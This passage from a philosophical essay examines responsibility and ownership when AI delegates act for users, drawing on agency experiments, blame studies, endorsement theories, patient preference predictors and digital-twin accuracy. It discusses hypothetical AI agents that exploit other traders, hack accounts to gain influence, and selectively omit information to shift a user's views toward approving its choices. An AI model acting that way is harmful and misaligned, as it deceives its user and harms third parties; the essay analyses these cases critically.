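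An anonymous draft, *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, proposes almost the reverse. It describes an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. She never overrides the agent's trades because they look like the ones she would make. When the agent begins to exploit less informed traders, she can see the trades, but they feel like her own, and people don't usually check whether their own ordinary actions are wrong. The draft calls this a moral shield. Unlike a person who disengages, who notices the harm at least dimly and explains it away, the investor hasn't noticed that there is anything to explain.

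The draft bases this on experiments in which people felt more agency over an action when it was easy to select, for example because a cue had prepared them for it. The draft suggests that recognising an AI's choice as "what I would have chosen" has a similar effect. That is a large extrapolation, because the people in those experiments performed the action themselves.

The moral shield is a prediction, and the draft presents no data to support it but does propose a test. Players would share a limited resource in a game while either a generic or a personalised AI took over more and more of their decisions. If the hypothesis is right, felt agency will fall steadily with the generic AI, but with the personalised one it will hold up or even rise, and fall only as the AI approaches full autonomy. Players will also be slow to stop the personalised AI if it turns aggressive, and will still feel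 that its moves are theirs. A drop in their sense of agency as soon as the aggression starts would count against the hypothesis.

According to the draft, the shield should be strongest when an AI suggests or drafts an action and the user can still choose or refuse. With a full delegate, the user no longer makes that choice. If the draft is right, Lena should worry less about a delegate that buys a bike while she is at work than about an assistant that shows her exactly the bike she would have picked and waits for her fingerprint to approve the purchase.

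Nobody seems to have run this experiment yet, and the closest evidence mostly goes against the hypothesis. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people write an essay with AI suggestions. One group's suggestions were based only on the sentences each person had highlighted while reading, and the other's on the full articles. The analysis covered 46 participants, split almost evenly between the groups. Those with personalised suggestions edited the text less, but they felt less autonomy and ownership and gave themselves less credit. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people felt more ownership of AI-generated text when they had more influence over it, but not when it was merely personalised.

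In the game that Didion and colleagues used, when participants chose the direction, the computer did exactly what they intended. Their time estimates still showed no sign that they felt agency over the character's movement. Their ratings did go up, but we would expect that from people who had really controlled the direction.

None of this refutes the draft. A few highlighted sentences are a poor substitute for three years of trades, and the essays involved no harm for anyone to overlook. Qin and colleagues' results support half of the prediction, because people changed less of what the personalised AI wrote. But they also felt that the text was less their own, which looks more like distance than closeness.

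The two hypotheses call for different precautions. If distance is the problem, it should help to make Lena spell out what her delegate may say, since that makes it harder to let the machine lie for her. If closeness is the problem, she may approve whatever looks familiar, and she needs to see how a message would affect the seller before it goes out. The same person could have both problems, since Lena might feel distant from a generic shopping agent and too close to a digital twin that writes just like her.

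### "It didn't feel like me"

Suppose Lena tells the seller that she is not responsible for the story because she did not feel that she was telling it. She did not tell it, but the lack of that feeling does not show that she is not responsible.

The women who ordered the shocks are a clear counterexample. They decided whether the victim would suffer, knew what would happen, and earned money from it. If their time estimates show that they felt no agency, that tells us something about how the feeling works but gives the victim no reason to forgive them. The estimates did not differ between participants who only passed on the experimenter's orders and those who gave their own, so the measure does not detect who made the decision, which is one of the first things we need to know before we blame someone.

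People can also feel agency over things they did not do. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues, a participant wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, especially if they heard the instruction for each movement beforehand. If the experimenter's arms had hit someone, the participant would not have been to blame, however strong their feeling of control.

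Lena could reply that the feeling is still evidence, because people usually feel less agency when they have less control, and the drone operators with only one option did have less choice. That is fair, but we can check her control directly from the mandate, the settings and the messages. The feeling was also an imperfect guide for the drone operators. In the last emergency every available action led to a crash, so even those who had several options and felt responsible could not have prevented it.

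If lacking a feeling of agency were an excuse, users could also excuse themselves too easily. The surest way to avoid responsibility would be to choose a delegate that never shows its messages and takes only the vaguest instructions, but users should have to answer for those choices.

The moral shield raises a harder problem because it affects what the user notices as well as what she feels. If the investor sees every trade but never realises that the trades take advantage of someone, she may lack the awareness that blame usually requires. On Zimmerman's strict view, she might have an excuse unless she knowingly did something wrong earlier. She has no excuse if we judge her as we judge the babysitter who forgets the allergy. The draft says that the shield does not absolve users. That seems right for an investor who could see the trades and could easily have asked who was losing money, but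 it is less obvious for a user whose delegate sends her forty notices a day.

Lena may feel that a choice was hers, but that does not settle whether it was. She may later reject a purchase that felt natural at the time, and the question then is whether she stands behind it on reflection.

### How observers divide the blame

The seller has to judge Lena without knowing what she felt. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people make such judgements with a story like Alice's, in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and steals money. Participants rated the blame of the user and of the AI separately, each from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less.

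When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, participants gave the user 87 points on average and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user got 50 and the AI 74. In a third version, the AI decided on its own to seek money to gain influence, and then hacked the accounts. The ratings hardly changed (49 for the user and 73 for the AI). Ratings of who had caused the theft followed the same pattern.

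It makes sense to blame the user less for asking only for money, because that user did not ask for a crime. But an onlooker often can't tell whether somebody gave a vague instruction innocently or in the hope that the machine would cheat. This is worrying because people seem more willing to cheat through a vague instruction, as in the die-roll experiments, and may also get less blame for it.

The near-identical ratings of 50 and 49 are harder to justify. One user set the goal that led to the theft, while the other did not even ask for money. Perhaps participants blamed both for using such a powerful system at all. That could be a good reason, depending on what the users knew about the system.

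Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out. Participants saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing. When the story included the AI's developer, they saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of one, even though the user had done nothing different. Their view of the AI did not change. On Kiener's view of answerability, finding another responsible person does not reduce what the user has to answer for.

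### Credit for the good results, blame for the bad

A delegate can also do something well, and then its user may want the credit. In 2023, Porsdam Mann, Earp and others argued that generative AI affects credit and blame differently. Credit for a good result depends on effort and skill, so it is harder to earn if a machine did most of the work. But a person can deserve blame for a bad result just by being careless, which is no harder when using AI.

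Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether personalisation changes this, with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. In their scenario, Robin writes a blog post by hand, with a standard language model, or with one trained on Robin's earlier writing, then quickly skims the post and publishes it. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation.

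When the post was useful, participants in the US and Singapore gave Robin nearly 18 points more credit, out of 100, if Robin had used the personalised model rather than the standard one. Participants in the UK gave 14 points more. The difference in China was 5 points and not statistically significant. In the three countries with usable data on the handwritten post, participants gave Robin about as much credit for using the personalised model as for writing by hand. Some explained that the personalised model had drawn on Robin's own earlier work.

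Personalisation made little difference to blame for the harmful post. In the US, the UK and Singapore, blame did not differ significantly between the two models. Chinese participants blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personalised one, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for factors such as experience with AI. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing without AI.

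In every group, Robin also got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. This fits the asymmetry, but Earp and colleagues warn that participants rated credit and blame on separate scales, so comparing them directly may mean little. The finding that personalisation affects credit is more reliable.

If people judge delegates in the same way, Lena would get more credit for a good bargain made by a digital twin than for one made by a generic agent, but no less blame for a generic agent's lie than for a twin's. That conflicts with Constantinescu's condition that users are responsible only if the software draws on their own data and values. But Robin's position isn't quite the same as Lena's, because Robin could see the finished post before choosing to publish it, whereas Lena's delegate sent its messages without showing them to her.

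### From popular blame to deserved blame

Lena can use these results to predict how people will react, but not to decide whether she deserves that reaction. The British and American participants read the same story about Robin, and only the British blamed Robin significantly more for using AI. The blame Robin deserves for the post cannot depend on the reader's nationality. People's reactions may also depend on their own character. *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments* found that people with a stronger sense of agency judged others more severely for causing harm by accident.

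The high ratings of blame for AI are also hard to take literally if software cannot deserve blame. Participants may have blamed the AI as one might blame the brakes for a crash, to identify what went wrong. If so, their ratings of 74 points for the AI and 50 for the user measure different things, and we should not infer that the AI deserves about one and a half times as much blame as the user.

Popular judgements can still affect what happens to Lena. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so people's intuitions about AI may influence who has to pay. Those intuitions may also help turn a user into a moral crumple zone, if the user is the only human in the account of what happened.

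The reasons people give are more useful than their ratings. Many people who blamed Robin said Robin should have checked the post before publishing it. That reason is a good one because Robin could easily have checked, and it applies whichever tool Robin used. The seller could make a similar complaint if Lena had never read her delegate's conversations. If she had read the first few and found nothing wrong, the complaint would be much weaker, even if most onlookers still blamed her.

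## Endorsement: what makes a choice one's own

The neighbours mostly want to know what Lena has to answer for, but Lena may also want to know whether her delegate's choices were her own. Suppose the tenants' association voted on whether to cut down the courtyard's chestnut tree to make room for bike racks, and her delegate voted yes. Lena had never heard of the motion, so she had no intention about it either way. She has grumbled about bike parking for years, but she also spends most summer evenings under that tree.

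Many philosophers explain what makes a choice someone's own in terms of endorsement, meaning that the person stands behind the choice or the desire that led to it. They disagree about what endorsing involves and whether it matters how someone came to endorse what they do. Their theories were designed for people who act on their own desires, so they need some adjustment to fit Lena's vote.

### Desires, values and policies

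In a 1971 essay, reprinted in Gary Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982), Harry Frankfurt compares three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it. He wants the drug, but he also wants his desire to stay off it to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and thinks it lets him say that the force making him take the drug is not his own. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He couldn't stop, but he takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to move him.

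Lena fits none of these descriptions. She has no second-order volition about the vote only because she doesn't know about it, whereas the wanton addict has none because he is indifferent. A closer case, in one of Frankfurt's footnotes, is someone who admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by the same desires, without knowing what they are. Frankfurt points out that he need not already have those desires. So Lena might sincerely want to vote however her delegate thinks best and still not want the tree cut down.

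Watson objected that second-order volitions are just more desires, and that a person could be as indifferent to them as the wanton addict is to his craving. Frankfurt had said that a decisive commitment leaves no further question open, but Watson thought this arbitrary. He distinguished what people desire from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket, but he sees nothing good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and aims they would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life.

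Watson's view suits delegates better because he thinks people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires should move them. Lena can ask that about the vote without knowing whose desire produced it. If she values the tree more than the bike racks, the vote wasn't hers, even though it would satisfy a wish she has had for years. A delegate that copies her could easily make this mistake, because her messages and purchases are probably better evidence of what she wants than of what she values.

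But agreement with Lena's values can't be enough. If a neighbour votes to save the tree, he does what Lena thinks best, but it is still his vote. Watson says a free agent's actions flow from her values, so Lena's values must have some connection to what the delegate does.

The philosopher Michael Bratman (2017) argues in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that people govern themselves when a coherent practical standpoint guides what they do. This standpoint includes plans and general policies, such as how much weight to give various considerations. According to a review of *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman thinks control by such policies counts as the person's own control because intentions help make her the same person over time. Lena might have a policy of never giving up something old and irreplaceable for convenience. If she has given the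 delegate that policy, and the delegate votes to keep the tree because of it, her policy guides the vote even though she never thinks about the tree.

A person can control their future behaviour without governing themselves. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the sirens. Bratman says that Ulysses managed himself successfully but did not govern himself, because it was the ropes that held him back while the sirens sang. Similarly, a man who has his delegate block his late-night gadget purchases may not be governing himself when the block stops him at midnight.

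Bratman also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he decides to stay and later switches, each decision may be his own, but he governs himself less over time than if he had kept to the first. A delegate that estimated Lena's preferences afresh for every motion could reduce her self-governance in the same way. It might vote for the tree in March and for the bike racks in May, following her mood each time.

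None of the conditions so far concerns where a person's values or policies came from. But in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state conditions people to want the lives it gives them, and they may endorse their desires wholeheartedly. Watson raises this case against Frankfurt and admits that it is a problem for his own view too. In 1991, John Christman responded by adding a condition about history. A desire is a person's own only if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection on this must also be minimally rational, uninhibited and free of self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) gives the standard case, in which indoctrination leaves someone unable to question her own attitudes, so that her "programmers" govern her.

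### Four things a user can endorse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who endorse their motives as acting with their own permission, though not necessarily at their own command. Permission is enough for the willing addict because the craving is already his and he takes the drug himself. He only has to settle which of his desires he endorses. With a delegate, the user doesn't perform the act and may not have the motive either. If Lena lends a friend her car, she permits the friend's trip to the coast, but that doesn't make the trip Lena's choice. For a delegate's choice to be the user's own, something about the user, such as a decision or a policy, must also help explain why the delegate chose it over the alternatives.

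Lena could endorse any of these:

- the delegate ("I trust it")
- a policy ("don't vote to cut down healthy trees")
- a particular vote, before the delegate casts it
- a particular vote, after the delegate has cast it

Endorsing the delegate only permits what it does. It explains why software votes on Lena's behalf, but not why the software votes yes. There may be exceptions when a person values the deference itself. A nun who has vowed obedience might regard every task her abbess sets as fully her own, but few people regard a shopping agent's choices that way.

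Endorsing a policy can make a vote Lena's own to the extent that the policy determines how to vote. "Don't vote to cut down healthy trees" determines the vote on cutting down the chestnut even if she never hears of the motion, whereas "vote sensibly" leaves nearly the whole decision to the delegate. It is harder to call the vote hers if the delegate only inferred the policy from her old messages, because she may never have adopted it.

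Mistakes complicate this. Suppose the delegate has Lena's tree policy but wrongly believes that the chestnut is diseased, and votes to fell it. The vote then rests partly on a belief that isn't hers. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* criticises the view that a desire is one's own if one ratifies it at a higher level, because that view doesn't extend to beliefs. The problem is worse with a delegate, which may act on many facts that its user has never looked at. It seems best to say that this vote wasn't Lena's, since it destroyed the kind of tree her policy was meant to protect.

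If a user endorses a vote before her delegate casts it, the vote is normally hers, provided that she understands the motion and that the delegate would not have voted that way if she had said no. She is then much like someone who signs a ballot that a friend has filled in for her.

Endorsing a vote afterwards usually comes too late to explain why it was cast. Lena can ratify a purchase, but that doesn't make it true that she chose it. If something is still going on, however, she can make its continuation her own choice. People often love the names their parents chose for them and would refuse to change them, so keeping those names is their own choice. Suppose voting stays open until Sunday. If Lena sees the yes vote on Friday, agrees with it, and would otherwise have changed it, she is like the willing addict, since the vote now stands partly because she wants it to. If voting has closed,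 she can only say that she would have defended the same position.

### Approving everything unread

Suppose the delegate asks before every act, and Lena taps "approve" forty times a day without reading anything. Formally, she has endorsed each act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to a person's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. Lena feels none, but this could be because she has accepted an act or because she hasn't noticed it, and not noticing an act can hardly make it hers.

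Watson's view gives a clearer result, since the user has made no judgement about any of the forty acts. She has probably judged that her evenings are worth more than the time spent reading the notices. On Bratman's view, she may have a policy of not reading them. That policy is her own, but it doesn't commit her to either side on the chestnut.

Her taps therefore only permit what the delegate does. If she read every tenth notice and corrected any mistakes she found, the delegate's choices in general would begin to reflect her judgement, although she might still have rejected any given choice she didn't read.

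### Approving because the delegate has changed one's tastes

Now suppose Lena reads everything and approves the vote to fell the tree because she agrees with it. A year ago she would have voted the other way. Since then, the delegate has summarised all the news from the association for her. It has described the chestnut mainly as a maintenance cost and left out letters from an elderly neighbour whose flat becomes unbearably hot without the shade.

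Frankfurt would probably say that the vote is Lena's. He considers a willing addict whose addiction was deliberately caused by someone else, and says that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who flick different switches for the same light at the same moment. The comparison fits Lena's case if the company behind the delegate set out to change her mind. If nobody intended the change, there may be no second person to share the responsibility.

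Looking at the content of her new values doesn't help much either. Reath (1998) explains in *Autonomy, ethical* that some philosophers count any values as autonomous if the person accepts them on her own, while others require the ability to revise one's values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones. But preferring bike racks to a tree isn't unreasonable, and many people come to that view without software.

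Christman's condition does better because it concerns how Lena came to prefer the bike racks. The test is whether she would have objected if she had watched the delegate write its summaries. She might not mind that it kept mentioning bike parking, as a friend who loves cycling would, but she would probably mind that it hid the neighbour's letters. If her preference depends on her not having seen those letters, it fails the test, and so does her approval of the vote.

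By the time Lena answers this question, the delegate has already changed her. She may be grateful for the summaries whether or not they included the letters. Christman can reply that the delegate impaired her ability to reflect, but then he needs a way to tell which influences do that. Otherwise his theory is incomplete, which is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's criticism of accounts that simply stipulate which influences are bad. A partial remedy would be to show Lena the letters and ask her again. If she still prefers the bike racks, that is some reason to count the preference as her own, but not a conclusive one, because she may now care less about shade than she used to.

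A user's approval is therefore also weak evidence that a delegate is working well, because a delegate could get a perfect approval rate either by learning what Lena likes or by shaping her preferences to match its choices.

### "It wasn't me"

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about people who let an AI system speak for them and then disown the result. It analyses 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions, including those that others take on her behalf, do not fit her values. In one example, which is close to Lena's vote, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it,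 and the comment misstates her position.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small model screened out the irrelevant ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model rated each of these, from none to severe, for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where the potential was at least moderate, the model also checked for signs that the distortion had happened. In a test on 50 conversations, its severity ratings exactly matched a human's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

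Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The model flagged signs that users had actually acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500, and signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048%.

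In one group of about 50 cases, users sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and then regretted it, often immediately. The summary of these cases illustrates what users said with the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are not exact quotations.

These users had more control than Lena has over her delegate, since they could read each message and had to send it themselves. If they were right to disown the messages, even approving something beforehand does not guarantee that it is one's own. Watson's essay suggests that this is because a strong desire can temporarily change what a person thinks is worth doing. Someone desperate to win back a partner may briefly believe that a manipulative message is a good idea, but their approval then reflects the desire more than their values.

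But people may regret the messages simply because they turned out badly. Many led to rejection, blocking or worse arguments, and people also regret sincere letters that go badly. Sharma and colleagues treat regret as a sign that an action did not fit the person's values, so their method can't distinguish regret over a bad outcome from regret over a message that didn't fit those values. It would also miss a message that was unlike its sender but got a loving reply. The researchers think their rates are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. They had only a handful of clear examples for checking this part of the classification.

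They found no cases in which users had actually adopted value judgements that were not their own. This offers only limited reassurance, because the method depends on users noticing and complaining. Someone whose values Claude had changed as thoroughly as the delegate changed Lena's would have seen nothing to complain about.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where users had acted against their values, as expected, since the researchers often identified those cases by the users' regret. Still, a good rating at the time is weak evidence that someone will stand behind a message later.

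### Answerable without owning, owning without blame

Suppose a man's former partner receives one of these messages and asks him why he wrote it. "It wasn't me" may be true in the sense that the message does not express what he values, but he still owes her an answer because he sent it. He can say that he panicked and let a chatbot write for him, and she can decide what she thinks of that explanation.

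Lena is in a similar position if she hates the vote to fell the tree. On Smith's view, she may strictly have to answer only for handing over the vote, because the vote itself didn't come from her own judgement. The neighbours would hardly notice the difference. If they ask why she voted against the tree, she would honestly have to say that she let software vote because she expected the motions to be trivial, and they can criticise her for that. Not having endorsed the vote is no better an excuse than not having felt any agency over it, because a user could arrange either one by not checking what the delegate does.

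Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his desire for the drug and, in Frankfurt's view, is not responsible for taking it. He need not be a counterexample, because he also lacks control. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that neither addict controls what he does, so they differ only in whether the action expresses who he is. Lena had some control, since she could have kept the vote for herself or switched the delegate off, whereas the unwilling addict has tried everything to stop. Maya is much more like the unwilling addict, because her employer runs her twin and won't let her turn it off.

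A person can also own a choice without being to blame for it, even when the result is terrible. Suppose the delegate follows Lena's policy and votes to keep the chestnut, which every inspection has found healthy. The tree stays, and a month later a branch falls on a neighbour. Lena stands behind the vote and would cast it again on the same evidence. The choice was her own, but she is not to blame for the injury, because nobody could have known that the branch was rotten.

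Lena is harder to judge if her delegate hid the neighbour's letters. Suppose she later reads them and still prefers the bike racks, so that the vote to fell the tree is arguably her own. When she approved that vote, she did not know that felling the tree would make someone's flat unbearable. Frankfurt might still hold her fully responsible, as he does the willing addict whom somebody else got addicted. That seems too harsh if she had no reason to suspect that the summaries left anything out. She can own the preference and still have an excuse for the harm, at least until she reads the letters and has a chance to change her vote.

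## Whether predicting a choice is the same as making it

Suppose Lena's AI delegate always votes in her tenants' association as she would have voted at the meeting. It votes to cut down a chestnut tree, although she had never heard of the motion and had given the delegate no policy about trees. Still, since she would have voted the same way, it may seem fussy to deny that the vote was her choice.

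### The perfect predictor

The argument that the vote was her choice goes roughly like this:

1. A choice is a person's own if it depends on her values, her tastes and her way of judging things.
2. A perfect delegate's choices depend on all of these. If Lena had cared a little more about shade, it would have voted to keep the tree.
3. So its choices are her own.

The perfect delegate's vote changes whenever Lena's would, whereas a delegate that tossed a coin could match her vote only by luck. So something about Lena explains why the perfect delegate voted yes.

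The reply is that a choice is an act by the person choosing, so a correct forecast of it is not itself a choice. A psychologist who knew Lena well enough to predict her vote could write "yes" on a slip of paper and put it in a drawer. The word on the slip would depend on her values as closely as the delegate's vote does, but nobody would call the slip her choice. Handing it in as a ballot would give it an effect but would not involve any act by Lena.

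Choosing also settles a question for the person who chooses. A woman may be certain to accept her partner's proposal, and her sister may know it. But if the sister accepts for her, the woman isn't engaged. Even if the sister's predictions are never wrong, the woman hasn't committed herself and can still refuse.

A proxy vote counts because the voter authorised the proxy, even if the proxy guesses wrong about what she wants. This answers the objection that people often vote by proxy but nobody gets engaged by proxy. Suppose a neighbour secretly copied Lena's perfect delegate and used it to cast her vote. The association would record the same vote, but the neighbour would have taken it from her, and she could object to that while agreeing with the result.

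It is also unclear which choice a perfect delegate would copy. Lena might vote to fell the tree after a glance at the agenda, but to keep it after hearing her elderly neighbour describe the flat in July. Somebody has to decide which of these situations the delegate should imagine. If the delegate's manufacturer decides, the vote depends on that company as well as on Lena.

So the first premise is too weak, and even a perfect delegate's vote is not Lena's choice merely because it matches the vote she would have cast. Often she won't mind. If the delegate reorders her washing powder, she wants the right box and doesn't care whether she chose it.

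### What Lena owes her neighbours

At the next meeting, the elderly neighbour asks Lena why she voted to fell the tree. Lena can't give any reasons for the vote, because she never weighed the proposal. She could ask the delegate, which might point to eleven messages in which she complained about bike parking. Those messages would explain the delegate's prediction, but Lena would mislead her neighbour if she gave them as her reasons for the vote.

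She should explain why she let software vote. She should also read the motion, listen to the neighbour and say what she thinks, since she didn't do so before. If she changes her mind and voting has closed, she can support a new motion.

The perfect delegate voted as Lena would have at the meeting, so the neighbour can't complain that her absence changed her vote. But Lena might have asked a question that made somebody else reconsider, and the delegate copied only her vote. The neighbour also lost the chance to be heard by someone who was deciding. Bonagiri and colleagues list "simulated participation" among the risks of digital twins, and worry that simulated people could replace real participation, consent or democratic consultation.

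How much this matters depends on what the vote is for. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes that language models vote for shareholders according to their predicted preferences. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, suggests that digital twins could spare citizens from having to judge large numbers of policy proposals. A small shareholder in a large company mostly registers a preference, and nobody expects to hear her reasons. In an association of thirty neighbours who share a courtyard, voting is also part of how they deal with each other, so a forecast is a poorer substitute for a member's own vote.

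### Substituted judgement in medicine

Doctors and relatives often have to act on a guess about what someone would choose. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers a severe brain injury after her heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

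The usual standard in such cases is substituted judgement, which means deciding for someone by asking what they would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (others should act on the answer). Neither part implies that the patient decided. Even if S's husband correctly says that she would refuse the tube, he and the doctors still have to decide to remove it.

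Researchers can't check such guesses against the wishes of a patient in S's condition, so they ask people who can still decide what treatment they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and ask their relatives to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* summarises a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives, in which the relatives guessed wrong about a third of the time. In the dementia studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median rate of agreement was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

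Even a high rate of correct predictions may not show that relatives know the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, relatives were right 76.5% of the time overall and 96% of the time when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right slightly more often. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the relatives scored between −0.02 and 0.18.

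In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people, using traits such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that this would treat each patient as typical of people with the same traits. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, health records and answers to questionnaires. Nobody had built one at the time.

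Some critics of the P4 say that getting the right answer isn't enough, because respect for a patient also depends on the method. A hospital that tossed a coin about S's feeding tube would not have respected her, even if the coin landed on what she wanted. The P4 does much better than a coin because it uses evidence about S, but the philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives aren't held to this standard. If S had told her husband last month that she would never want a feeding tube, he could report this without knowing why, and nobody would accuse him of disrespect.

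That reply works, but the husband is repeating a decision that S had already made. A model that infers her wishes from emails about other things has no such decision to repeat. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, add that a P4 could cite its evidence, such as an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. Relatives could then judge how much weight to give the email. This seems a better use of the model than asking it for a verdict.

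The philosopher Jakob Mainz also objects that patients may care how others work out their wishes. S might hate having a program read her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the P4 or exclude some of their data. They also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning how often relatives misjudge patients' wishes. So some people who seem to care who decides may mainly care about accuracy.

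*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that treatment should reflect the patient's own values. Earp and colleagues point to an early prototype, built by other researchers, that predicted up to 70.6% of preferences correctly, about as accurately as relatives do. They also accept that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) shouldn't copy every choice a patient would make. For example, doctors should not withhold an injection that fits a patient's deeper values just because a morbid fear of needles would have made the patient refuse it.

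Respect for S, then, is the reason to ask what she would have wanted, and predicting her wishes accurately is most of what anyone can still do to respect her. That prediction is justified partly because nobody can ask her. Lena is awake and her delegate could send her a message, so the same justification doesn't apply to her. But she can authorise the delegate to predict her choices, a chance S may not have. Lena's permission justifies the delegate's voting at all, and the accuracy of its predictions determines how well it does the job.

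### How well models predict individuals

The best-known accuracy figure for digital twins, 85%, comes from the first version of a study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then answered survey questions as each of them. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the figure means the model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Since people repeated only about 80% of their answers, the model got a little under 70% right.

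This matters for the medical dispute because Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 with 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives. The figures for relatives are plain percentages, so the comparison overstates the model's advantage.

The current version of Park and colleagues' study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives plain percentages for 150 survey questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on the twins and on 1,784 of the people. The questions included how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job. They scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 gets 0.833.

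| What the prediction used | Park and colleagues: identical answers | Peng and colleagues: closeness, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.629 |
| Nothing about the person | 59.3% (the commonest answer) | 0.734 (the model alone) |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Detailed information about the person | 72.8% (interview and surveys) | 0.748 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | Not reported for these questions |

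The two columns use different measures, so figures can only be compared within a column. In Park and colleagues' study, detailed information raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over always guessing the most common answer. In Peng and colleagues' study, it made almost no difference to closeness, though it did help the twins distinguish between people. Even so, the average correlation between twins and humans was only 0.20 (1 would be a perfect match in ranking and spacing), and it was lower for political questions.

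A newer model may explain some of the difference between the studies, though Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without improving their results. The questions probably matter more, since Park and colleagues predicted survey attitudes partly from other survey attitudes. Their participants also played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. In these games, the twins with the most information predicted no better than guessing the average choice for everyone, which is discouraging for a delegate meant to bargain.

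Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show how a twin can score well while capturing little about its human. Most people give fairly similar answers to many questions, so a model that predicts the average answer will usually be close. In all four datasets, predicting the average human answer for everybody worked better than using the twins. The researchers then looked only at the differences from the average that persisted when people answered again. Most of these were specific to a question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The twins captured about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%.

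The twins captured about a quarter of it on ten questions about support for policies, and almost none on the other questions. So a delegate may be better at predicting how Lena would vote than which bike she would like, although Peng and colleagues' weak results on politics give some reason to doubt this. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that twins could reproduce average results without showing which people differed from the average, and that newer models did not reliably fix this.

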